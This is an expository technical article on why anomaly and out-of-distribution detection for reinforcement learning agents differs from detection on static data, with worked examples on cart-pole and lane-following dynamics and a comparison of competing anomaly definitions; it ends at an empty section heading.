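# Why Anomaly Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents Differs from Anomaly Detection on Static Data

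## What anomaly detection and reinforcement learning each assume

Anomaly detection is the branch of statistics and machine learning that looks for observations that depart from what is normal for some process. Banks use it on card payments, and factories use it on machine readings. Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. People combine the two when they want a warning that a trained agent has run into conditions its training did not cover, such as a weakening motor in a robot or a car camera that has slipped out of position. Whether an existing detector works on the agent's data depends on what each field assumes.

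### Scoring single points

The usual method of anomaly detection starts with data recorded during normal operation. An engineer fits a model that gives every possible observation an anomaly score, a number that is higher for more abnormal observations, then chooses a threshold and flags whatever scores above it. Most of the method's appeal is that it needs no examples of anomalies. *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009) gives the case of spacecraft fault detection, where collecting such an example would mean having an accident.

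Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, put the target of all this into one line. Let $p^+(x)$ be the probability density of normal data. The anomalies are then the set

$$A = \{x : p^+(x) \le \tau\}$$

with $\tau$ small enough that normal data rarely land in $A$. Hardly anyone knows $p^+$ in practice, so detectors estimate it, or estimate something that ranks points in roughly the same order. The ranking is what counts. Taking $-\log p(x)$ instead of $p(x)$ turns the scale upside down, so that rare points score high, and loses nothing.

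Kernel density estimation puts a small bump of width $h$ on each training point and adds the bumps up. The anomaly score is the negative logarithm of this total, so it is low where training points are crowded and high far from all of them. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark of detectors for agents, that the method works poorly when each observation has many features or when $h$ is badly chosen.

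**Distance.** The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the mean of the normal data, after allowing for how the features vary and how they vary together:

$$z = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, and $z$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance. Suppose two sensor readings each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) have the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their Mahalanobis scores are about 4.2 and 80. The second score is much higher because the readings normally rise together, and in that point one is high while the other is low.

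Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied this distance to the internal activations of an image classifier. They fitted one Gaussian per class to the activations, with a shared covariance, and scored each new image by its distance from the nearest class. With the threshold set to accept 95% of images from CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs, their detector rejected 90.9% of images from an unrelated collection, compared with 45.6% for the best earlier method.

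An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. After training on normal data alone, it should rebuild normal inputs well and abnormal ones badly, so the squared reconstruction error serves as the anomaly score. But Mittag and colleagues warn that an expressive autoencoder can sometimes rebuild abnormal inputs with little error too.

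*Isolation Forest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2008) introduced an algorithm that isolates anomalies instead of building a profile of normal data. The algorithm picks a random feature, splits the data at a random value of that feature, and repeats on each side until each point is alone. Because anomalies are few and different, they usually take fewer splits to isolate than normal points. The anomaly score is based on the average number of splits across many random trees, with fewer splits meaning more abnormal.

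**Classifier confidence.** A classifier outputs a probability for each class. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) takes the largest one, $\max_k p(y=k\mid x)$, and treats a low value as a sign that the input may be misclassified or out-of-distribution. Classifiers are often confident and wrong, and a network that recognises handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91% in the paper's tests. But it usually gave genuine digits even higher confidence, so the score still helped separate digits from noise, although it was meaningless as a probability of being correct.

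That paper also coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise.

### Thresholds and AUROC

Suppose a detector gives five normal observations the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and four anomalies the scores 5, 6, 8 and 9. A threshold of 4.5 catches all four anomalies but also flags one of the five normal observations, so the true-positive rate is 100% and the false-positive rate, the share of normal cases that set off an alarm, is 20%. Raising the threshold to 7.5 removes the false alarm but misses half the anomalies. No threshold catches every anomaly without a false alarm, because one normal observation scores higher than two of the anomalies.

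Researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare scores without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the anomaly scores higher in 18 of them (the anomalies scoring 5 and 6 fall below the normal case scoring 7), so the AUROC is 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

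On this scale, Hendrycks and Gimpel's confidence score reached 0.90 at distinguishing digits from random noise. With a program that labels parts of speech, trained on newspaper text, it reached only 0.61 at distinguishing that text from weblogs. The weblogs were close in style to the newspapers, and anomalies that resemble normal data are hard to detect with any score.

AUROC does not depend on how rare anomalies are. If one observation in 10,000 is anomalous, a detector that catches every anomaly at a false-positive rate of 1% has an AUROC of at least 0.99, yet it raises about a hundred false alarms for every real anomaly. AUROC also does not measure detection delay, the number of steps between the start of an anomaly and the first alarm, though this omission hardly matters for a set of unordered photographs.

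### Independent draws from one distribution

When there are no anomalies to test on, a common way to set a threshold is to score a fresh batch of normal data and pick the value that 99% of the scores fall below. Future normal data should then cause false alarms about 1% of the time.

That expectation depends on the assumption that the data points are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which underlies the standard use of all five scores. Ruff and colleagues state it explicitly in their formal set-up. Because the distribution is fixed, the 1% from the test batch also applies to next month's data. Independence means that a moderate number of points is enough to estimate the threshold well, and that false alarms are scattered rather than bunched together. It also means that the order of the points carries no information, so shuffling the data before scoring would lose nothing.

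People who build detectors know the assumption is an idealisation. Ruff and colleagues discuss training data that contain unnoticed anomalies, for instance because a machine had already begun to degrade when recording started. They also mention normal data that shift over time, as when the lighting changes or a different manufacturer supplies the recording device. The methods still start from the assumption, and these cases are departures from it. A static detector is one that scores each data point alone, without using its order in time or the action that led to it.

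### Anomalies in context and in sequence

Classic anomaly detection has some use for ordered data. Chandola and colleagues divided anomalies into three types, two of which cannot be identified by looking at a single point in isolation.

A *point anomaly* is abnormal compared with all the rest of the data, like a card payment far above anything the customer usually spends. A *contextual anomaly* is abnormal only in its setting. Chandola and colleagues give the example of a shopper who spends $100 a week, except in Christmas week, when the bill reaches $1,000. A $1,000 bill in July is an anomaly, even though the same amount appears every Christmas. In a *collective anomaly*, a combination of points is abnormal, though each point may be ordinary. One of their examples is a heart trace that stays at a low value for too long, although the low value is not abnormal by itself. Another is a computer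 log in which a buffer overflow, a remote login and a file transfer together indicate a break-in, although each event also occurs harmlessly elsewhere in the log.

The mathematics extends to these cases fairly easily. For a contextual anomaly, Ruff and colleagues replace the density $p^+(x)$ with a conditional density $p^+(x\mid t)$, where $t$ is the context, often the time. For a collective anomaly in a sequence, they use the joint density of a stretch of points, $p^+(x_t,\dots,x_{t+s-1}\mid t)$. A stretch can be very improbable under the joint density even when each point in it is unremarkable on its own.

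Chandola and colleagues observed that most techniques of their day assumed no relationship among the data points. But methods for sequences have existed for decades. The cumulative-sum procedure, which detects a lasting shift in an average, dates from 1954, and *Outlier Detection for Temporal Data* (Gupta et al., 2014) surveys methods that use time as context. So order in time alone cannot explain how an agent's data differ from static data. The explanation also depends on where the agent's data come from.

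### An agent and its trajectory

A standard practice task in reinforcement learning is to balance a pole hinged to a cart by pushing the cart along a track. In Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, a widely used simulation of the task, the agent receives four numbers at each step: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It can push the cart left or right, always with the same force, and it earns a reward of 1 for every step. The run ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees from upright, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre of the track, or the run reaches 500 steps.

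A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of a task like this. It consists of states (here the four numbers), actions, rewards, and a transition function, $P(s'\mid s,a)$, which gives the probability of each next state $s'$ given the current state $s$ and the action $a$. In the simulator, the equations of motion determine the next state exactly, so one outcome has probability 1. On a real cart, a draught or dirt on the track would spread the probability over a small range of next states.

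The agent's side of the arrangement is its policy, the rule for choosing an action in each state, which textbooks write as $\pi(a\mid s)$. A crude policy for the cart would be to push right whenever the pole leans right, which moves the cart back under the pole, and to push left whenever it leans left. Say the pole starts a degree to the right. The agent pushes right, the cart moves, and the pole begins to swing back the other way. That produces four new numbers, from which the policy picks the next push. The record of one such run is a trajectory:

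$$S_0, A_0, R_1, S_1, A_1, R_2, S_2, \dots$$

with $S$ for states, $A$ for actions and $R$ for rewards. Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook, write that the MDP and the agent "together" give rise to this sequence.

Two of the conventions in that chapter matter for monitoring an agent. The Markov property requires that the next state depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on what the state includes. If the state in the cart task left out the two velocities, it would lack the Markov property, because an upright pole could be at rest or swinging through the vertical on its way down.

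The other convention sets the boundary between the agent and the environment. Sutton and Barto usually count a robot's motors, linkages and sensors as part of the environment, because the agent cannot change them at will. A motor that loses half its force therefore changes $P(s'\mid s,a)$ but not the policy. The agent still pushes right when the pole leans right, but with half the force.

An MDP differs from what static detectors assume because its successive states depend on each other by construction. A pole that leans 5 degrees to the right now will not lean 10 degrees to the left one step later. The MDP fixes the transition rule $P(s'\mid s,a)$, but how often the agent reaches each state (the state visitation distribution) also depends on the policy, so the mix of states that a detector sees is not fixed. The term "out-of-distribution" therefore needs more care here than it does for photographs,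 and any claim that an agent is out-of-distribution has to name the distribution. *DEEDEE* (2025), which presents a fast detector for agents, applies the term to whole environments in which the agent's experiences fall outside the distribution of its training experiences. Others apply it to single states or transitions.

One can treat the current state and action as the context, in the sense of Chandola and colleagues, and look for next states that are abnormal given that context. But in the shopping example, the context is the calendar, which no shopper or fraud analyst can influence. In the cart example, the context consists of a push that the agent chose and a state that its earlier pushes helped bring about.

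*Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller, Illium and colleagues, 2022) classes images, video, audio and text together as static sources that involve no sequential decisions, even though video and audio unfold in time. Mittag and colleagues similarly object that benchmarks for time-series detectors typically ignore an agent's actions.

An agent's trajectory depends on the agent's own choices, whereas a passive time series is unaffected by what its observer does. How much of a method designed for passive time series still works on an agent's trajectory?

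## How an agent's actions produce the data a detector sees

Part of every passive time series method also applies to an agent's trajectory. A formula for the trajectory's probability shows which part by separating the agent's contribution to the data from the environment's.

### The probability of a trajectory

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe how a trajectory comes about step by step. The environment draws a starting state. The policy then draws an action given that state, the environment draws the next state given both, and these last two draws repeat until the run ends. Multiplying the probabilities of all the draws gives the probability of the trajectory $\tau$:

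$$p(\tau) = \rho(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states and $T$ is the number of steps. The formula omits the rewards, which don't affect the argument.

For independent data the corresponding product is $\prod_i p(x_i)$, with the same $p$ every time. For a simple passive time series it is $\prod_t p(x_{t+1}\mid x_t)$. Someone who records an agent's states but not its actions gets a series of this second form, in which the probability of the next state is

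$$P^{\pi}(s'\mid s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

The sum mixes the policy with the environment. If $P^\pi$ changes, either of them could be responsible.

Recording the actions keeps them apart. Suppose the transition function changes from $P$ to $\tilde P$ while the policy stays as it was. Divide the trajectory's probability after the change by its probability before, and the starting state and all the policy factors cancel:

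$$\frac{\tilde p(\tau)}{p(\tau)}=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\tilde P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}$$

So a detector can find evidence of a changed environment only in how next states follow from states and actions. By the same cancellation, the actions the agent picks in each state are the only evidence of a changed policy.

The formula assumes that each action depends only on the current state, which isn't true for many robots. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that nearly every recent large robot policy predicts a chunk of actions from one observation and carries out several of them before using a new observation. For such a robot, the policy factor has to include the older observation. The transition factor stays the same, which is one reason to build a detector on it.

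### The state visitation distribution

A static detector ignores these factors, and all that matters to it is the state visitation distribution. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from recorded data, distinguishes the distribution at a single time step, $d_t^\pi(s)$, from its average over the run, $d^\pi(s)$. Each step's distribution follows from the one before:

$$d^\pi_{t+1}(s')=\sum_s\sum_a d^\pi_t(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

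Both $\pi$ and $P$ appear on the right-hand side, so a change in either can move the distribution. For example, suppose a robot works in an aisle and occasionally visits a loading dock. At each step in the aisle it tries the dock door with probability 0.2, the door always opens, and the robot returns after one step at the dock. In the long run it spends a sixth of its time there. If the door starts to stick half the time, the robot gets through with probability 0.1 per step, and its share of time at the dock falls to one eleventh. A new policy that tries a working door half as often produces the same share and the same statistics for the sequence of states. A detector therefore cannot distinguish the two changes from the states alone, but it could with a log of the robot's attempts.

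How far can the distribution move? *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), a paper on learning with an approximate model of the environment, contains a bound. It measures the gap between two distributions by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any event. If the two policies differ by at most $\epsilon_\pi$ and the two transition functions by at most $\epsilon_m$ at each step, then two runs with the same starting distribution have state distributions that differ after $t$ steps by at most

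$$t\,(\epsilon_m+\epsilon_\pi)$$

With a combined difference of 0.01 per step, this upper bound reaches 1, the maximum possible total variation distance, at step 100. The bound therefore allows small differences per step to completely change where the agent goes, but they may not, because deviations can also die out or cancel.

### Compounding error

Deviations grow when an agent responds badly to an unfamiliar state, which leads it to an even less familiar one. Researchers have studied this most closely in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. The program trains on states that the expert reached, but once it starts acting, its own actions determine which states it reaches.

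Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the best-known bound, which two of them had proved in an earlier paper. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the *expert* visits. Let every step cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost over $T$ steps. Then

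$$J(\text{learner})\le J(\text{expert})+T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the probability that the learner departs from the expert at some point in the run, which is at most $T\epsilon$. The other comes from the steps after a departure. The learner may then be in states that the expert never visited, where $\epsilon$ does not limit its errors, so the bound assumes the maximum loss for every remaining step.

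Mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps. Ross and colleagues cite an example from sequence prediction, in which a program predicts each output from the previous one. Suppose the sequence has 100 steps and the program's error rate is 0.001 when it receives the correct previous output. If it always received the correct output, it would make 0.1 mistakes on average. If it receives its own predictions instead, it can average about 4.7. This happens when the outputs are yes-or-no and a wrong output stays wrong until a second error flips it back.

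The extra cost can grow linearly with $T$ when mistakes are easy to undo. Let $u$ be the largest extra cost of one wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and measure $\epsilon$ on the states the learner visits. The extra cost is then at most $uT\epsilon$. If the expert could recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant, but if one mistake ruins the rest of the run, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound grows with $T^2$ again. Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger to make $\epsilon$ small on the states the learner visits. The learner acts, the expert says what it should have done in the states it reached, and the learner trains again on the enlarged data.

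Foster and colleagues later showed that switching to the logarithmic loss in training makes the imitator's error grow only linearly with run length when the expert is deterministic, provided that the learner's class of policies contains the expert's and uses the same parameters at every step. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer runs did not make the imitator relatively worse. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), however, found a strong dependence on run length and suggests that the main cause may be learners that cannot represent the expert's policy.

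With continuous actions, such as steering angles, an imitator's error can grow exponentially with the length of the run. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs problems where this happens to every smooth, deterministic imitator, even though the expert is also smooth and deterministic and disturbances die out on their own. The $T^2$ bound still holds, but it counts any disagreement with the expert as a full mistake. A learner with continuous actions almost never matches the expert exactly, so its $\epsilon$ is close to 1 and the bound is useless. The paper also shows that sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid the problem. How fast errors compound therefore depends on the task and the training method, and quadratic growth is a worst case under particular conditions.

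An agent trained by reinforcement learning has an advantage over one trained by imitation because it met many consequences of its own mistakes during training. A fault or a change in its surroundings can remove that advantage. In an example from Müller and colleagues, an agent drives over a shelf because someone has moved it. Products fall off, block the way and damage the agent.

The only external change in this example was the shelf's new position. The agent may have followed its usual policy when it hit the shelf, and the products fell as they normally would. But the blocked floor and the damaged agent are also unlike anything in training, and a static detector would treat them as separate anomalies. The number of flagged observations would therefore be a poor measure of how many things went wrong. The detector's scores might well be highest at the end, when products cover the floor, although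 an alarm would have been useful before the collision.

### Performative prediction

Models can also affect their own data outside reinforcement learning. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts whether a loan applicant will default. If the prediction is unfavourable, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper represents this effect with a distribution map $\mathcal D(\theta)$, which gives the distribution of applicants and outcomes that results from using the model with parameters $\theta$. Ordinary supervised learning is the special case in which $\mathcal D$ is the same for every $\theta$.

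If the bank replaces its model, the data shift even though the economy has not changed. The usual response is to retrain on the new data, which shifts the data again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data depend weakly enough on the model. Without such conditions, it may never converge. In one of their examples, the model predicts a single number, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining therefore makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever. A detector fitted to the "normal" data of one round would flag every point in the next round as abnormal.

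Perdomo and colleagues note that any performative prediction problem can be recast as reinforcement learning. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) treats the examples as independent draws from $\mathcal D(\theta)$ when the model is fixed. A static detector fitted after the bank's new model goes live could therefore keep its usual guarantees until the next update. An agent's steps, however, depend on earlier steps in the same run, so they are not independent even when the policy is fixed. A detector can also become performative itself. If an alarm makes the agent brake, the alarm changes the data that the detector will score next.

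### A worked example

The following example is an illustration made for this text, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A vehicle follows a lane, and its state $s$ is its offset from the centre line. Control engineers write $u$ for the action, here a steering correction, which frees the letter $a$ for a coefficient:

$$s'=a\,s+b\,u+w,\qquad u=-k\,s$$

The noise $w$ stands for wind and bumps. It is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and independent at every step. Normally $a=1$, so the vehicle keeps its offset unless it steers; $b=1$, so a correction of one unit moves it by one unit; and $k=0.5$, so the policy corrects half the offset at each step. Substituting the policy into the first equation gives

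$$s'=(a-bk)\,s+w=0.5\,s+w$$

Once the vehicle has been driving for a while, the variance $V$ of the offset is the same from step to step. It must satisfy $V=(a-bk)^2V+1$, and therefore

$$V=\frac{1}{1-(a-bk)^2}=\frac{1}{1-0.25}=\frac43$$

Three detectors monitor the vehicle. A state detector flags large offsets. The other two predict the next offset and flag large prediction errors. The state-only predictor predicts $0.5s$, while the action-conditioned predictor, a dynamics model with the correct coefficients for normal operation, predicts $s+u$. The table gives the variance of the quantity each detector checks, in normal operation and after each of three changes.

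| | Offset (state detector) | Error from state alone | Error from state and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.33 | 1 | 1 |
| A: $b$ becomes 3 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| B: $k$ becomes 0.1 | 5.26 | 1.84 | 1 |
| C: $a$ becomes 1.2 and $b$ becomes 1.4 | 1.33 | 1 | 1 |

### Case A: the steering becomes three times as strong

An offset of 2 still produces a correction of −1, but the correction now moves the vehicle by −3, to −1 plus noise instead of the normal +1 plus noise. The fault has changed the factor $a-bk$ from 0.5 to −0.5. The variance depends only on the square of this factor, so it stays at 4/3. Because the offset is Gaussian with mean 0 both before and after the fault, its distribution is the same from the first step after the fault onwards. Every detector that scores single states therefore has an AUROC of 0.5 here, and more data or better density estimation cannot improve it.

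The transitions look quite different. Both predictors output $0.5s$, but the next offset is $-0.5s+w$, so the error is $-s+w$, with variance $4/3+1=7/3$. The squared error on a single step has an AUROC of only about 0.63, but averaging it over more steps separates the two conditions increasingly well. Only the order of the data distinguishes the two conditions. The correlation between neighbouring offsets changes from 0.5 to −0.5, and shuffling the record would erase that difference.

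The match is exact only at a strength of 3. At a strength of 2, the faulty vehicle's offset would have a variance of 1, so the vehicle would stay closer to the centre line than a healthy one, and a detector that flags large offsets would do slightly worse than guessing. A policy that corrects for deviations can therefore keep the states looking normal when the environment is abnormal. Experiments are needed to determine how often trained agents do this with real faults.

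### Case B: only the policy changes

Suppose a software update makes the steering gentler, so that the vehicle corrects a tenth of its offset at each step instead of half. The road and the steering gear are unchanged. The factor becomes $1-0.1=0.9$, and the variance of the offset rises to $1/(1-0.81)$, or about 5.26. A state detector whose threshold was set for 1% false alarms before the update now raises an alarm on about 19% of steps. The alarms also cluster, because consecutive offsets have a correlation of 0.9.

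Adding the previous state does not solve the problem, because the state-only predictor learned the effects of the old policy along with those of the road. It still predicts $0.5s$, but the vehicle's next state is now $0.9s+w$, so the variance of its error is $0.16\times5.26+1$, or about 1.84. The action-conditioned predictor receives the gentler corrections as input and predicts $s+u$, so its only error is the noise $w$.

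A method for passive time series can raise an alarm as readily when the agent changes as when the world changes, and only a detector that takes the action into account can tell the two apart. Whether that detector should stay quiet when only the agent has changed depends on how one defines an anomaly. A vehicle's operator, for example, may want to know that it is wandering twice as far from the centre line. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) describes this as a gap in transition-based detectors, which miss an agent that has moved into unfamiliar states where each transition is still predictable.

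### Case C: the road and the steering change together

Now suppose the road slopes away from the centre, so that an uncorrected offset grows by 20% per step, and the steering becomes 40% stronger. With the original policy, the factor is still $1.2-1.4\times0.5=0.5$. The action is still $-0.5s$ and the next offset is still $0.5s+w$, so states, actions and transitions have the same joint distribution as in normal operation. A detector that only observes the agent therefore cannot detect the change, whatever it computes from the record.

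The change still matters, because the software update from case B, which was harmless on the normal road, would now make the factor $1.2-1.4\times0.1=1.06$. Offsets would grow by 6% per step, doubling about every 12 steps, until the vehicle left the road.

Case C is an instance of a construction in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020), a study of learning to control linear systems. Under the policy $u=-0.5s$, every pair of coefficients with $a-0.5b=0.5$ produces the same data. One such pair is $a=0.5$ and $b=0$, which describes a vehicle whose steering has no effect, on a road banked so that the vehicle rolls back towards the centre by itself.

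Engineers have known about this problem for decades. Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, worked out when data recorded under feedback determine the system, for feedback that is linear, noise-free and constant in time. The problem also arises in nonlinear systems. A deterministic policy takes only one action in each state, so its trajectories contain no direct evidence about what any other action would have done there. In the trajectory formula, changing $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for actions the policy never takes in $s$ does not change the probability of any trajectory.

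The ambiguity also weakens the good result in case B, where the action-conditioned predictor had the correct coefficients, 1 and 1. An engineer who fitted it only to data from the original policy could just as well have arrived at 0.5 and 0, which ignores the action. That model would have predicted correctly throughout normal operation and then raised the same false alarm as the state-only predictor. Including the action as an input is therefore not enough; the training data must also show what happens when the action varies.

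Pelckmans's (2010) lecture notes on system identification give two remedies: switching between feedback settings, or adding an outside signal to the input. Data from both $k=0.5$ and $k=0.1$ on the normal road give two equations, $a-0.5b=0.5$ and $a-0.1b=0.9$, whose only solution is $a=b=1$. Random exploration during training produces some of this variety, which helps the engineer fit a model of normal behaviour. But the training data cannot reveal a change that happens after deployment, when the policy may have stopped exploring.

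To detect case C after deployment, the vehicle would have to add a small random correction $v$, so that $u=-0.5s+v$. The action-conditioned predictor's error then becomes $0.4v+w$, and the detector can check whether this error is correlated with $v$. If $v$ has a standard deviation of 1, the estimated effect of $v$ on the error is four standard errors from zero after about 100 steps, but the correction doubles the variance of the offset in normal driving. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 adds only 1% to the variance, but the same certainty then takes about 10,000 steps.

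Simchowitz and Foster proved that this kind of trade-off is unavoidable for a controller that must learn an unknown linear system. Its extra cost over $T$ steps, compared with the best linear controller, must grow at least roughly in proportion to $\sqrt T$, because the actions that reveal the system differ from the actions that control it best. *Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) gives the condition under which the extra cost can grow only as $\log T$, which is that the changes the controller cannot observe under its best policy also do not alter which policy is best. The lane example does not meet this condition. If the cost of each step is $s^2/2+u^2$, the best setting is $k=0.5$ on the normal road and about 0.56 after the change in case C. The vehicle should therefore steer a little harder after the change, but it cannot learn this from its own record unless it sometimes steers differently.

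## Competing definitions of an anomaly in reinforcement learning

Whether a detector should flag the gentler steering in case B depends on the definition of an anomaly, and researchers have proposed several. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, complained that the field had no common understanding of what "out-of-distribution" means for an agent. Most proposals adapt a definition from image classification that works well there but is incomplete for agents.

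### The definition from image classification

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier's data as pairs of an input $x$ and a label $y$, drawn from a joint distribution $P(X,Y)$. Covariate shift changes the inputs but not the labels, as when a classifier trained on photographs of dogs receives sketches of dogs. Semantic shift changes the labels, as when a new class appears, and the inputs change too. In the standard version of the task, an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it belongs to none of the classes in the training data. A typical test trains a classifier on six of the ten handwritten digits and treats the other four as OOD. If the training digits are 0 to 5, anyone can check that an 8 is OOD, and an alarm is clearly warranted because every answer the classifier could give would be wrong.

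An agent has no such list of classes. Its actions are the nearest thing to labels, but they do not sort states into known and unknown kinds. The agent in the cart task pushes left or right in every state, including states it has never encountered, and no state requires a third, unknown action. Haider and colleagues add that a state can have more than one correct action, because different policies can choose differently and be equally good. In the cart task, every step earns the same reward, so a policy that balances the pole left of centre can earn as much as one that balances it right of centre.

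Confidence scores are also a weaker guide to anomalies in reinforcement learning, because an agent may assign a probability of 50% to each of two actions in a familiar state where either action works. In a classifier, the same split between two classes indicates uncertainty about the input.

### Three test cases

The definitions can be compared in three situations involving the lane-following vehicle. In normal operation, the policy corrects half the vehicle's offset at each step, and the offset has a variance of 4/3.

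In the displaced start example, the vehicle starts 10 units from the centre line, more than eight standard deviations from its usual position. The state is new, but the physics of the road and steering is normal, so the offset halves on average at each step and returns to its usual range after three or four steps.

In case A (strong steering), each correction moves the vehicle three times as far as it should. This changes the physics but not the distribution of the offsets.

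With a noisy sensor, the vehicle receives the reading $s+n$ instead of its true offset $s$, where $n$ is independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. Although the fault is only in the sensor, it changes where the vehicle goes because the policy steers by the reading. The true offset now follows $s'=0.5s-0.5n+w$, and its variance rises from 1.33 to 1.67.

### Rarely visited states

The most direct adaptation of classic anomaly detection replaces the density of normal data with the state visitation distribution. A state is then OOD if

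$$d^\pi(s)\le\tau$$

*DEEDEE* traces the first practical detector for agents, by Sedlmeier and colleagues, to the related idea that epistemic uncertainty should be high where data are sparse. Epistemic uncertainty is the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from having too little data. The detector uses the epistemic uncertainty of the agent's actions as the anomaly score of a state.

Work on learning from a fixed set of recorded data extends the definition of an anomaly to actions. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) adds noise to a state or an action, uses a model trained on the recorded data to restore the original, and treats a large error as a sign that the state or action is out of distribution. Unfamiliar actions matter in this setting because the data do not show what they would lead to.

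Under this definition, the displaced start is an anomaly, but the strong steering is not, because it doesn't change how often any offset occurs. The noisy sensor is an intermediate case. A threshold that normally flags 1% of readings would flag about 7% of the noisy ones, and the rest would look ordinary.

### A changed environment

Haider and colleagues define anomalies by changes in the agent's environment rather than by the agent's states. Let $\mathcal M_A$ be the MDP in which the agent trained, and let $\Gamma$ be a perturbation that turns one MDP into another. Samples from $\mathcal M_A$ are in-distribution and samples from $\Gamma(\mathcal M_A)$ are OOD. The perturbation must change the transition function, so observation noise does not qualify, because it hides part of the state from the agent but leaves the dynamics unchanged. Under this definition, only the strong steering is OOD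 among the three test cases.

Haider and colleagues consider two extremes of perturbation strength. If the perturbation is minor, so that $\Gamma(\mathcal M_A)\approx\mathcal M_A$, the policy should perform as before and nobody can expect an alarm. If it is severe, performance should suffer and the detector should raise an alarm. They acknowledge that this may oversimplify, and the strong steering fits neither extreme. The change is large, but a cost that depends only on the size of each offset and correction would stay the same. The size of a change in $P(s'\mid s,a)$ therefore does not determine how much reward the agent loses.

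Under this definition, the label also depends on where a sample came from, not on what it looks like. After the dock door begins to stick, the robot's transitions are exactly as likely as before as long as it drives along the aisle without trying the door. They all still count as OOD because they come from a perturbed MDP. Haider and colleagues accordingly label every transition after the start of a perturbation as OOD in their tests.

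Müller and colleagues represent the condition of the environment by a variable of its own, the context. They borrow the block contextual MDP from Sodhani, Meier and colleagues (2021), in *Block Contextual MDPs for Continual Learning*, a study of agents that must keep adapting. The friction between a car and a wet road is an example of a context: it affects how the car moves, but the car's cameras do not measure it. In Sodhani and colleagues' version, a function maps each context $c$ to a reward function, a transition function and a set of possible observations:

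$$\mathcal M(c)=\{R^c,T^c,\mathcal O^c\}$$

Müller and colleagues keep only the transition function and the state space, $\mathcal M(c)=\{T^c,S^c\}$. They chose this model because the context can change in the middle of a run. They then divide the contexts into a normal set and an anomalous set that do not overlap and together include everything. The task is to find a function $p$ such that

$$p(c)>p(c')\quad\text{for every normal } c \text{ and every anomalous } c'$$

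In the terms of the first section, this condition requires an AUROC of 1 over contexts. Müller and colleagues introduce $p$ as a density, but a frequency would not always satisfy the condition. Snow may be normal for a car and still be rarer than dirt on its camera, which is an anomaly. So someone has to construct $p$ as a score and decide beforehand which contexts are normal, because the formula does not determine that.

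The strong steering is an unfamiliar context, but the displaced start is not, because it leaves the transition function and state space unchanged. The noisy sensor qualifies if "state" means the reading the agent receives. However, Müller and colleagues doubt that simple sensor noise is worth detecting, since engineers can anticipate it and train agents to withstand it.

This version leaves out the reward function, so it doesn't cover an agent that pursues the wrong goal in an unchanged environment. *OIL-AD* (2024) applies the same division into normal and anomalous sets to whole trajectories. Under its definition, either an unexpected transition or an anomalous intention, represented as a different reward function, can cause an anomaly.

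### Sensory and dynamics anomalies

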